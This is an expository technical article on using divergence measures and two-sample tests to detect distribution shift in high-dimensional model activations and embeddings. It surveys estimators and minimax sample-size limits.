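# Can divergence estimates detect distribution shift at deployment in high-dimensional model representations?

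## Distribution shift, representations and divergences

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. If a model answers 95% of its evaluation questions correctly and users then send different kinds of questions, its accuracy may no longer be 95%. Measuring the new accuracy directly requires grading answers on live traffic, which is slow and expensive, so teams that run models often compare inputs instead. They convert each input into a vector of numbers inside the model and compute a divergence, a single number for how much the live vectors differ from the test vectors. Statistical theory gives reason to doubt this practice, because the sample size needed for an accurate estimate can grow exponentially with the length of the vectors, and these vectors are long.

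Suppose a team tests a language model on 1,000 prompts and then deploys it. A month later, the team picks 1,000 prompts at random from the logs, runs both sets through the model, and records the activations of one hidden layer at the last token of each prompt. Each prompt yields 4,096 numbers, so the team has two sets of 1,000 points in a 4,096-dimensional space. It wants to know whether the two sets of points differ and by how much.

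*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies a case close to real practice. It compares 1,000 prompts from before deployment with 1,000 from after it in each of 192 settings. The settings were made by splitting WildChat, a log of a million user queries to OpenAI models, by date, user group and location. The paper's measures include MAUVE, which divides the vector space into cells and compares the share of each set's prompts that falls in each cell.

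The 4,096 numbers form a representation, which is a vector that a model computes for an input. A representation can be a hidden-layer activation, as it is here, or an embedding, which is a vector meant to summarise a whole text. The evaluation prompts form the reference sample and the logged prompts form the deployment sample. The reference data have distribution P and the deployment data have distribution Q, with densities p and q where densities exist. The ambient dimension, d, is the number of entries in the vector. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions along which the vectors vary near a typical point, and it may be far smaller than d. For example, points along a bent wire in a room have ambient dimension three and intrinsic dimension one.

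### Kinds of shift

DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a dataset-testing software library, classifies shifts by which part of the joint distribution of a model's input X and the label Y it predicts has changed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation of label to input does not, so P(X) ≠ Q(X) but P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). This happens when a vehicle detector trained on clear daytime pictures is used in fog. Under label shift, the frequency of the labels changes but each class looks the same as before, so P(Y) ≠ Q(Y) but P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y). This happens when a detector trained on equal numbers of target and non-target pictures is used where targets are rare. Under concept drift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but the relation of label to input changes, so P(X) = Q(X) but P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X). Real shifts often combine all three.

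Comparing inputs cannot detect pure concept drift. If users keep asking the same tax questions after the tax rate changes, the input vectors keep the same distribution, but the model's answers are wrong. Label shift usually does change the inputs, since a different mix of classes produces a different mix of pictures, but the team could not distinguish it from covariate shift using the inputs alone. Seegmiller and Preum treat changes in user prompts as covariate shift. This is a reasonable working assumption, but Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, point out that in practice it is usually impossible to verify that P(Y | X) is stable without testing for it explicitly.

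### Six divergences

A divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and positive when they differ. The common ones disagree about nearly everything else.

The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two densities, taken under the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx .$$

KL divergence is not symmetric, and KL(P‖Q) is infinite if P gives positive probability to a region where q is zero. For example, suppose 90% of deployment prompts follow the same distribution as the reference prompts and 10% are of a new kind. Then q = 0.9p wherever reference prompts occur, so KL(P‖Q) is −log 0.9, or about 0.105, but KL(Q‖P) is infinite.

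Rényi divergence adds a parameter, the order α:

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\int p(x)^{\alpha}q(x)^{1-\alpha}\,dx .$$

Rényi divergence gives more weight to regions where p is much larger than q as its order increases. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that the divergence never decreases as the order increases, that its limit at order 1 is the KL divergence, and that at infinite order it equals the log of the largest ratio p/q.

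Squared L2 distance, $\int (p(x)-q(x))^2dx$, integrates the squared difference between the densities $p$ and $q$ over the whole space. It involves no density ratio, so regions where one density is zero do not make it infinite.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\int|p(x)-q(x)|\,dx .$$

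The total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 to 1. (Some authors, such as van Erven and Harremoës, leave out the factor of one half, so their version runs from 0 to 2.) If a fair coin decides whether a single item comes from P or from Q, the best possible guesser names the source correctly with probability (1 + TV)/2. In the example with 10% new traffic, TV is 0.1.

Wasserstein distance brings in how far apart the points lie. Picture P as a pile of sand, and Q as the shape the pile should take. The distance is the cost of the cheapest way to move the sand, with cost equal to mass times distance:

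$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\| ,$$

where γ ranges over all plans that match points of P with points of Q. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, give an example that bears directly on representations with a low intrinsic dimension. Put P on a vertical line segment in the plane and Q on a parallel segment a distance θ away. For every θ other than zero, however tiny, the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation distance is 1. The Wasserstein distance is simply θ.

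Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, needs a kernel: a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), is close to 1 for near points and close to 0 for distant ones, and the bandwidth σ sets what counts as near. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=S_{PP}+S_{QQ}-2S_{PQ},$$

where $S_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two independent draws from P, $S_{QQ}$ is the same average for Q, and $S_{PQ}$ is the average similarity between a draw from P and a draw from Q. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, built the standard tests on this quantity. It is equally the distance between the averages of the two distributions after the kernel has mapped every point into a larger feature space. With a kernel of the type called characteristic, MMD is a true metric, as Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026), in *Minimax Lower Bounds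 of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*, note, so it is zero only when P = Q. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, list the Gaussian kernel as characteristic and the linear kernel, k(x, y) = x·y, as not. With the linear kernel MMD is just the distance between the two means, and a change in spread leaves it at zero.

### Two bell curves, one unit apart

Let P and Q be normal distributions with variance 1, where P has mean 0 and Q has mean 1. The log ratio log(p/q) is ½ − x. Since x averages zero under P, the log ratio averages ½, so the KL divergence is 0.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For total variation, the curves cross at x = ½, so P and Q differ most on the event "x is below ½". P gives that event probability 0.691 and Q gives it 0.309, so the distance is 0.383. Someone who sees one number could guess which distribution it came from correctly 69% of the time.

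| Divergence between the two curves | Value |
|---|---|
| KL | 0.50 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.00 |
| Squared L2 | 0.125 |
| Total variation | 0.383 |
| Wasserstein | 1.00 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | 0.42 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, σ = 10 | 0.098 |

The values in the last two rows differ by a factor of four, even though both rows describe the same pair of distributions. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) warns that squared MMD values are not comparable across kernels. An MMD of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kernel and its bandwidth.

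The same example works in 4,096 dimensions if every coordinate has an independent normal distribution with variance 1 and each mean shifts by 1/64. Since 64² is 4,096, the total shift again has length one, so the KL divergence is again 0.5 and the total variation distance 0.383. The true divergence therefore need not grow with the dimension, although the samples behave differently.

### Estimating a divergence from samples

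The team doesn't know P and Q, so it has to estimate the divergence between them from 1,000 points sampled from each. An estimator is a rule that turns samples into an estimate of the true value. Its bias is its average estimate, over many repetitions with fresh samples, minus the true value. Its variance measures how much the estimates scatter around their average.

In high dimensions, an estimator's bias can be much larger than both the true value and the estimator's random error. Suppose the team estimates the squared distance between the two means in the 4,096-dimensional example, where the true value is 1, using the squared distance between the sample means. In each coordinate, the difference between two averages over 1,000 points has noise with variance 2/1,000. Squaring makes the noise positive, so it adds 0.002 per coordinate on average, or 8.19 across all 4,096. The average estimate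 is therefore 9.19, about nine times the true value, and its standard deviation is only about 0.2, so repeating the estimate on new samples would give nearly the same wrong answer.

This quantity is squared MMD with the linear kernel, and the bias comes from terms that compare a point with itself. Liu and Gandy use an estimator that keeps those terms. They call it biased but consistent, meaning it approaches the true value as the samples grow. With 100,000 points in each sample, the bias here would be 0.08. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the version that drops those terms and is unbiased at any sample size. KL and related divergences have no equally simple correction, because their formulas contain the unknown densities.

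A convergence rate describes how fast the error falls as the sample size n grows. Halving the error takes four times the data at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ and 1,024 times the data at the rate $n^{-1/10}$. For divergences, the rate depends on the dimension and on the smoothness s, which is roughly the number of bounded derivatives a density has. *Nonparametric Estimation of Rényi Divergence and Friends* (Krishnamurthy, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2014) defines smoothness exactly, using the standard Hölder class. With s = 1, the density changes between two points by at most a constant L times the distance between them. With s = 2, the same limit applies to its first derivatives, and so on for higher s. Smoothness helps because a sample at one point then gives information about the density nearby. The plug-in estimator, the most direct one in the paper, uses this by estimating both densities and then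 inserting the estimates into the divergence formula.

A slow estimator might only show that someone picked a bad one. Minimax risk removes that excuse:

$$\inf_{\hat T}\ \sup_{p,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat T-T(p,q)\big| .$$

Here T is the true divergence and T̂ is an estimator of it. An estimator's worst-case error is its error on the pair of densities in the class where it does worst, and the minimax error is the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve. The minimax rate is how fast this error falls as the sample size n grows, and no estimator can beat it over the whole class. For divergences between densities of fixed smoothness, the rate becomes very slow as the dimension d grows. Because the rate describes the worst case, the divergence between the team's own two densities may be much easier to estimate, but the theorem doesn't establish how much easier.

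### Testing for a difference

A two-sample test checks whether two distributions P and Q differ, without estimating by how much. It computes a statistic from the two samples and rejects the null hypothesis P = Q if the statistic exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the probability of rejecting when P and Q are equal, and the tester fixes it in advance, often at 5%. Power is the probability of rejecting when they differ. The statistic can be any number that tends to be larger for unequal distributions, such as an MMD estimate or the accuracy of a domain classifier, which is trained to tell reference data from deployment data.

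The permutation test sets the threshold without any knowledge of P or Q. The tester pools all 2,000 points, then repeatedly shuffles the labels "reference" and "deployment" at random and recomputes the statistic. If P = Q, the labels carry no information, so the value under the true labels should look like another shuffled value. The p-value is the share of shuffled values at least as large as the true one, and the test rejects P = Q when the p-value is below 5%. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* illustrates the procedure with 70 points from each distribution and 2,000 shuffles. The test assumes independent draws, so if one user wrote 200 of the 1,000 logged prompts, the shuffled values no longer show accurately how much the statistic varies by chance.

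Run this on the 4,096-dimensional example, with the badly biased squared distance between means as the statistic. No single coordinate would give the shift away, since the shift is 0.016 and the noise in each coordinate about 0.045. But the shuffled values carry the same bias as the real one. They cluster around 8.2 with a standard deviation of 0.18, the real value is typically near 9.2, and the test rejects almost every time. A number that is useless as a measurement works well as an alarm. (The example is a kind one. Real activations are not independent normal variables, and shifts need not appear in the mean.)

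### What a network does to a divergence

The team compares activations, but its concern may be the prompts themselves. The data-processing inequality connects the two. For any function h, including a neural network or one layer of it,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{h(X)}\|Q_{h(X)})\le \mathrm{KL}(P_X\|Q_X),$$

and the same holds for total variation. Van Erven and Harremoës prove it for Rényi divergence of every order from zero upward. For total variation the reason fits in a sentence: every event about h(x) is also an event about x, so the search for the event with the largest gap covers fewer candidates after processing than before.

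A real difference between representations therefore implies a difference between inputs. But inputs can differ even when their representations are the same, because the network may have discarded whatever differed. For example, an embedding model that converts text to lower case gives identical vectors to the upper-case and lower-case versions of a prompt. If all the reference prompts are in lower case and all the deployment prompts are in upper case, the total variation distance is 1 between the prompts and can be 0 between the vectors.

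The inequality applies to true divergences, not to their estimates, which can easily rise from one layer to the next. It also doesn't hold for every measure in the table. Doubling all coordinates neither adds nor removes information, but it doubles the Wasserstein distance and divides squared L2 by 2^d. Similarly, multiplying the data from the two bell curves by ten raises MMD from 0.098 to 0.42 if the kernel stays fixed at σ = 10. Differences in such measures across layers or models may therefore reflect only the scale of the activations.

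The inequality limits how much the model's behaviour can change if the rest of the model computes its answer from the representation alone. The frequency of any behaviour, such as refusal, can then differ between reference and deployment data by at most the total variation distance between the representations. A distance of 0.383 would allow a change of anywhere from zero to 38 percentage points. This limit does not apply to the team's vectors, because a language model also uses the activations of earlier tokens when it writes its answer.

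### Detecting, measuring and judging a shift

The team wants to know "whether and how far" the prompts differ. This involves detection, which is determining whether P and Q differ at all, and measurement, which is estimating how large the divergence is, within a stated error. People who ask these two questions usually also want to know the consequence, which is whether a shift of that size changes how well the model does its job.

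It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Liu and Gandy list two such errors. Failing to reject P = Q does not show that the distributions are equal, since the test may have lacked power. And with enough data a test will in practice always reject, because no two real datasets come from exactly the same distribution. To address the second problem, according to DataEval's documentation, one of its detectors counts at most 75 deployment items in its significance formula, however many arrive, so that it detects only shifts in the mean of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. Liu and Gandy prefer to reverse the hypotheses. Their equivalence tests start from the assumption that the divergence is at least some margin θ, so a rejection counts as evidence that the distributions are close. Choosing a sensible θ still requires knowing how large a divergence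 does harm.

Dolin and colleagues test separately for distribution shift and for loss of performance in clinical prediction models. The first test's null hypothesis is that the data distribution is the same before and after deployment. The second test's null hypothesis is that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ, which the clinic sets, and this test needs correct labels from after deployment. The first test would flag a change in lighting that altered every pixel but no prediction, while the second would not. Seegmiller and Preum also measured both shift and performance in each of their settings. They estimated the divergence between prompts from the deployment setting and an older or otherwise different set, and separately had a judge model compare answers from two models, one fine-tuned on each set.

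## Theory of estimation: how sample needs grow with dimension

The number of samples needed to estimate a divergence depends on the assumptions made about the two densities. Krishnamurthy and colleagues assume that the densities p and q lie on the unit cube [0,1]^d, have a known smoothness s, and stay between two known positive constants. They also assume that both densities are periodic, which avoids problems at the cube's edges. Even under these favourable conditions, the worst-case error in several hundred dimensions falls extremely slowly as the sample grows.

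### From a plug-in estimate to a corrected one

To get at the Rényi divergence, the paper estimates the integral

$$T(p,q)=\int p(x)^{\alpha}q(x)^{1-\alpha}\,dx ,$$

since the divergence is log T divided by α − 1.

The plug-in estimator replaces p and q with kernel density estimates p̂ and q̂, which put a bump of width h on every sample point and average the bumps. This blurs the density, causing an error of about $h^s$ that grows with h. Only about $nh^d$ sample points lie within about h of any location, so the estimate also has random noise of about $(nh^d)^{-1/2}$, which grows as h shrinks. The two errors balance at $h=n^{-1/(2s+d)}$, where each is about $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, and the plug-in estimate of T has an error of the same order.

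Krishnamurthy and colleagues reduce this error with the von Mises expansion, a Taylor series for a quantity that depends on whole functions instead of single numbers. The expansion writes T(p, q) as T(p̂, q̂), plus a term linear in the errors p − p̂ and q − q̂, plus a quadratic term, and so on. The plug-in estimator stops at T(p̂, q̂). But the linear term is easy to estimate, because it consists of averages of known functions over the true distributions. One can fit p̂ and q̂ on half of each sample and take the averages over the other half. For the Rényi integral, the corrected estimate comes out as

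$$\hat T=\frac{\alpha}{n'}\sum_{i}\Big(\frac{\hat p(X_i)}{\hat q(X_i)}\Big)^{\alpha-1}+\frac{1-\alpha}{n'}\sum_{j}\Big(\frac{\hat p(Y_j)}{\hat q(Y_j)}\Big)^{\alpha},$$

where the X's and Y's are the n′ held-out points from P and from Q. Averages like these have noise of order $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. The rest of the error is now of the order of the squared density error, so this first-order estimator has the rate $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, or $n^{-1/2}$ if that is slower.

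The second-order estimator also adds the quadratic term, which contains integrals such as ∫ψp² with ψ known. The paper estimates these with a truncated Fourier series. The remaining error is of the order of the cubed density error, and the rate improves to $n^{-3s/(2s+d)}$, again no faster than $n^{-1/2}$. The second-order estimator reaches $n^{-1/2}$ once s exceeds d/4. The first-order estimator needs s above d/2, and the plug-in estimator does not reach that rate at any finite smoothness.

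The second-order estimator is the best of the three but the least practical, because it requires numerical integration over the whole d-dimensional space. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran it only in one dimension, and they recommend the first-order estimator for actual use.

### A limit on every estimator

A fourth or fifth correction might do better still, so the paper also asks what no estimator can beat. Its Theorem 2 covers the Rényi integral for every order α other than 0 and 1. The worst-case error cannot fall faster than $n^{-\gamma}$, with

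$$\gamma=\min\Big\{\frac{4s}{4s+d},\ \frac12\Big\}.$$

(The paper's introduction prints the first fraction as 4s/(ds + d). That is a misprint, as the proof makes clear.)

The proof constructs two cases that cannot be distinguished from the data but have different values of the integral T. It divides the unit cube into m small cubes and adds a ripple of height K to the density p in each one. A coin flip for each small cube determines whether its ripple goes up then down or down then up. The ripples change T by about K², however the coins land.

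A single sample point in a small cube does not help detect the ripples, because both signs of the ripple are equally likely. Two points in the same cube help slightly, since they share a sign. Among n sample points there are about n²/m such pairs, and each contributes evidence of order K⁴, so the ripples stay undetectable as long as n²K⁴/m is below some constant. Smoothness also limits the height of a ripple with width $m^{-1/d}$ and s bounded derivatives to about $m^{-s/d}$. The tallest undetectable ripples therefore have $m=n^{2d/(4s+d)}$ and $K^2=n^{-4s/(4s+d)}$. Any estimator must then be wrong by about K²/2 in at least one of the two situations.

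The second-order estimator's rate matches this lower bound, at $n^{-1/2}$, when s is above d/4, but is slower than the bound when s is below d/4. For s = 2 and d = 32, the estimator's error shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$ and the lower bound as $n^{-1/5}$. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times the data with this estimator, while the bound shows only that no estimator can do it with less than 32 times. For integrals of a single density, adding the third-order term closes this gap. Krishnamurthy and colleagues expect the same to work for two densities but doubt that anyone could compute it in practice.

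For squared L2 distance, the paper gives an estimator that has the rate $n^{-4s/(4s+d)}$ and needs neither density estimates nor numerical integration. The lower-bound proof doesn't cover this distance, but the paper conjectures that the same limit holds.

### The exponents in numbers

The table below gives the exponents for s = 2. The last column follows from the lower bound, since halving an error that falls as $n^{-\gamma}$ takes $2^{1/\gamma}$ times as much data.

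| Dimension | Plug-in | First-order | Second-order | Limit for any estimator | Data to halve the error at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.44 | about 5 times |
| 32 | 0.056 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 32 times |
| 768 | 0.0026 | 0.0052 | 0.0078 | 0.0103 | 2^97 times |
| 4,096 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 0.0019 | 2^513 times |

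Halving the error of an ordinary opinion poll takes four times as many respondents. Halving the error of a divergence estimate takes only slightly more than four times as many samples in ten dimensions, but about 1.6 × 10^29 times as many in 768 dimensions, a common length for text embeddings.

More smoothness would help, but the $n^{-1/2}$ rate at d = 768 needs s above 192, which is implausibly smooth. A normal density has derivatives of every order, but the theorem also fixes a constant L that limits how fast the derivatives may change. The 192nd derivative of the standard normal density is about 10^177 at its centre. Any class of densities that includes it at s = 192 therefore has such a large L that the $n^{-1/2}$ rate gives no useful guarantee at realistic sample sizes.

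### KL divergence and the smoothness of the ratio

Krishnamurthy and colleagues left KL divergence as an open question. Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2014), in *Influence Functions for Machine Learning*, extended the first-order correction to it and to many other divergences. Their tool is the influence function, which measures how much the divergence changes when one of the distributions gains a little extra probability at a point x. The KL estimator that results is

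$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=1+\frac1n\sum_i\log\frac{\hat p(X_i)}{\hat q(X_i)}-\frac1n\sum_j\frac{\hat p(Y_j)}{\hat q(Y_j)} .$$

The middle term is the obvious estimate. The other two cancel on average if p̂ and q̂ are exact, because p/q averages 1 under Q. Otherwise, they remove the first-order error. Kandasamy and colleagues also offer a version that leaves out one point at a time when fitting the densities, instead of splitting the sample in half. It converges at the same rate and did better in their simulations.

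Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2025) analysed the split-sample version of this KL estimator in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Closeness Testing for Continuous Distributions*. They proved that, if both densities stay above a positive constant, the probability of an error above ε shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, once ε is larger than roughly $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ and $n^{-1/2}$. At d = 768, this estimator needs s above 384 to reach the $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

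The newest result, in *Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (Holzmann and Meister, 2026), assumes smoothness β only for the ratio of the two densities. This matters for representations. Two densities of activations might both be very jagged, with sharp ridges where common phrases cluster, while their ratio changes gently because deployment has only made some topics a bit more frequent. The paper shows that its assumptions allow densities p and q too rough to estimate individually, however large the sample. One can still estimate the ratio by fitting a polynomial to it around each point, and then estimate the KL divergence with a correction like the one above.

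The resulting error is of order $n^{-1/2}$ if β exceeds d/2, and $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ otherwise. The second exponent is the same as for the first-order estimator, so with β = 2 in 768 dimensions it is again 0.0052. Holzmann and Meister thus match the old rate under a much more believable assumption, but don't improve on it. (They note that Berrett and Samworth reached $n^{-1/2}$ with smoothness of only d/4 in up to three dimensions, under smoothness assumptions on both densities.) They also need the ratio to always stay between known positive bounds. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* similarly assumes that the ratio lies between two positive constants, in its case to estimate KL and related divergences by a kernel method.

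### Measuring KL with nearest neighbours

A popular alternative avoids density estimates and looks only at distances between points. Take a reference point $X_i$. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference points, and $\nu_i$ the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the deployment points. If deployment points are scarce around $X_i$, then $\nu_i$ is large compared with $\epsilon_i$. With N reference points and M deployment points, the estimator is

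$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln\frac{M}{N-1}+\frac dN\sum_{i}\big(\ln\nu_i-\ln\epsilon_i\big).$$

The formula comes from estimating both densities at each reference point $X_i$. A ball of radius $\epsilon_i$ around $X_i$ contains k of the other N − 1 reference points, so the reference density at $X_i$ is roughly k/(N − 1) divided by the ball's volume. The deployment density is roughly k/M divided by the volume of the ball of radius $\nu_i$. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the log of their ratio is d ln($\nu_i/\epsilon_i$) + ln(M/(N − 1)), which the estimator averages over the reference points.

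The factor d makes the formula sensitive to small errors in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a consistent error of 1% in the ratio of the two distances changes the estimate by 41 nats, while the true divergence in the earlier 4,096-coordinate example was half a nat.

Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, worked out how fast the estimator's error falls in two settings, with k fixed. In the bounded setting, each density lives on a bounded region, stays above a positive constant inside it and drops to zero at the edge. With n points in each sample, the bias is then at most of order $(\ln n/n)^{1/d}$. Most of this bias comes from points near the edge, where part of the ball extends outside the region and the estimator underestimates the density.

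In the unbounded setting, the densities are smooth everywhere, with bounded second derivatives, and fall towards zero. The difficulty now comes from the tails, where points are so sparse that the nearest neighbours are far away and give little information about the local density. The bias is at most of order $n^{-2\gamma/(d+2)}\ln n$, where γ, which is at most 1, describes how much probability lies where the densities are low. It is essentially 1 for a normal distribution and ½ for the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

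Zhao and Lai then proved that no estimator has a faster worst-case rate in either setting, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. At d = 768, the exponent is about 0.0013 in the bounded setting, so halving the error takes about 2^768 times as much data. In the unbounded setting with γ = 1, the exponent is about 0.0026, so halving the error takes about 2^385 times as much data.

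These figures are far worse than the 2^97 for Rényi divergence, but the two results rest on different assumptions, so one shouldn't conclude that KL is that much harder to estimate. Krishnamurthy and colleagues assume that both densities lie on a known cube and are bounded away from zero. Zhao and Lai's bounded setting doesn't assume the region is known, and they remark that an estimator given its shape could correct for the edges and converge faster.

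Unlike the bias, the variance falls as fast as 1/n in every dimension, up to logarithmic factors, as long as p never exceeds a fixed multiple of q. Bias therefore makes up nearly all of the error bound in high dimensions. *A New Estimator of Kullback-Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (Çadırcı and Singull, 2026) gives conditions under which a near-identical formula converges to the true value, but it gives no convergence rate, so its theorem can't help the team choose a sample size.

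### Why the density ratio needs a limit

All of these guarantees assume some smoothness, and nearly all also limit how large p/q can get. Without smoothness, consistent estimation is impossible. Zhao and Lai give the example of a uniform q on [0,1] and a staircase-shaped p with m steps. If m is far larger than the sample size, almost every step contains one point or none, so one cannot tell from the data whether the steps differ in height.

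Dropping the limit on p/q is even more damaging for KL. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) proved that without it, the worst-case squared error is infinite for every estimator and every sample size, even when the data can take only two values. In the proof, P gives probability one half to each of two outcomes, A and B, and Q makes A extremely rare. If the probability of A under Q is 1 in 20,000, KL(P‖Q) is about 4.3 nats. If it is $e^{-10{,}000}$, KL(P‖Q) is about 4,999 nats. The chance that 1,000 draws from Q include no A at all is 95% in the first case and practically 100% in the second. The same data therefore fit both values, and making A even rarer raises the second value without limit.

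This example does not depend on high dimension, although high-dimensional data make the situation more likely. It only requires one kind of prompt to be common in one sample and nearly absent from the other.

Bu and colleagues also worked out how large the samples must be when the ratio is bounded. Suppose there are k possible outcomes and P never gives any of them more than R times the probability that Q does. For the worst-case error to vanish, the sample from Q must be large compared with kR/log k. (This holds under some side conditions, such as R being at least log² k.) The sample from P must be large compared with both k/log k and log² R. Methods that cut the vector space into cells, as MAUVE does, turn the continuous problem into this discrete one. With 500 cells and R = 50, kR/log k is about 4,000, already more than the 1,000 prompts in the team's deployment sample. Also, by the data-processing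 inequality, the KL divergence between the cell frequencies can't exceed the divergence between the vectors, and it may be much smaller if the shift happens inside cells.

Comparing P with an even mixture of P and Q, instead of with Q itself, keeps the density ratio from exceeding 2. The divergence then also never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, so it can't distinguish large shifts from very large ones.

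### Guaranteed minimum values for KL

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, showed that large KL divergences cannot be reliably bounded from below, let alone estimated accurately. If a method's lower bound must hold with, say, 99% confidence for all distributions, the bound it computes from N samples will almost never be above ln N. For N = 1,000, that is 6.9 nats. A lower bound of 100 nats would take about 10^43 samples.

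Even if the team knows P completely, a method that gives a lower bound on KL(P‖Q) with 99% confidence, whatever Q is, can rarely report a bound above ln N from N draws from Q. Let Q̃ be a distribution that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. Its density is at least 1/N times that of P everywhere, so KL(P‖Q̃) is at most ln N. With probability at least 1/4, N draws from Q̃ include none from P, and then they have the same distribution as N draws from Q. The method therefore reports a bound above ln N at least a quarter as often on samples from Q̃ as on samples from Q. Such a bound is false for Q̃, so the method can report it for at most 1% of samples from Q̃, and hence for at most 4% of samples from Q. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the corresponding limit for n samples from each of two unknown distributions.

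The limit covers neural estimators too. One well-known method, MINE, trains a network f to maximise the quantity

$$\mathbb{E}_P f(x)-\ln \mathbb{E}_Q\,e^{f(x)} ,$$

which never exceeds the KL divergence. The second expectation can depend almost entirely on very rare points where f is large, and a sample from Q will usually contain none of them. MINE's inventors had published a proof that the required sample grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced this to a misapplied inequality and found that the dependence is in fact exponential.

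Even subtle shifts can exceed 6.9 nats when there are many coordinates. If 4,096 independent normal coordinates have variance 1 and each mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the KL divergence is 4,096 × 0.1²/2, or 20.5 nats. Establishing a lower bound that high would take at least 780 million samples.

However, that requirement applies only to methods that must work for every distribution. If the team knew that its data were normal with variance 1, it could estimate the squared distance between the means without bias and divide by two. With 1,000 points in each sample, this would give 20.5 nats with a standard error of about 0.3. McAllester and Stratos say that methods tailored to particular distributions may avoid their limit. They also propose an estimator of mutual information, a special case of KL, that has no guarantee but gave realistic values in their experiments. An estimate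 of 20 nats from 1,000 samples may therefore be correct, but the theorem shows that trusting it requires assumptions in addition to the sample.

### Wasserstein distance

Estimating Wasserstein distance doesn't require a limit on the density ratio, but its sample needs grow at least as badly with dimension. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) analyzes the Wasserstein distance between a distribution and a sample of n points drawn from it, each given mass 1/n. This distance shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$ in d dimensions, so halving it in 768 dimensions takes 2^768 times as much data. No other way of estimating the distribution from the sample does better in the worst case.

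According to *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018), the distance is at least a constant times $n^{-1/d}$ for every distribution that has a density, whereas most of the results above apply only to specially chosen distributions. This is because covering a d-dimensional region with balls of radius ε takes about $\epsilon^{-d}$ balls, so n points can be within ε of most of the region only if n is about that large. With fewer points, most of the probability mass has to travel further than ε to reach any of them.

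The team, though, needs only the distance between the two distributions, which can be easier to estimate than the distributions themselves. *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* (2022) notes that the proof of the $n^{-1/d}$ limit for estimating this distance relies on pairs of distributions that are arbitrarily close together. For pairs that are clearly apart, the error for the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is based on squared distances, falls as $n^{-2/d}$ in five or more dimensions. At d = 768, halving that error still takes 2^384 times the data. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) adds that for a fixed, clearly different pair the estimate may fluctuate by only $n^{-1/2}$, but it can still have a large bias, as the nearest-neighbour estimator showed. The hard case, in which the two distributions are nearly the same, is also common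 in monitoring because it arises whenever little has changed.

Among the common divergences, MMD is the exception to the growth of sample needs with dimension. With a bounded kernel, it depends only on averages of bounded numbers, and Gretton and colleagues proved an error bound that falls as $n^{-1/2}$ in every dimension. MMD can therefore be estimated accurately with thousands of points. But it can be tiny for distributions that are far apart by other measures, so even a small error may be large relative to the MMD itself.

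### What the worst-case rates leave open

The team's own pair of densities may be far easier than the worst case in its class, and Zhao and Lai's simulations in one to three dimensions show how much this can matter. For two normal distributions with the same mean and different variances, the measured exponents of the nearest-neighbour estimator's bias were 0.90, 0.68 and 0.45 in one, two and three dimensions, compared with theoretical guarantees of 0.67, 0.50 and 0.40. Zhao and Lai explain that a normal density is flattest where it is lowest, so its tails cause less trouble than in the worst case. For two uniform distributions on different regions, however, the measured exponents (1.01, 0.51 and 0.34) almost exactly matched the theory. One therefore can't tell from the theorem alone whether the guaranteed rate is accurate or pessimistic for a particular pair.

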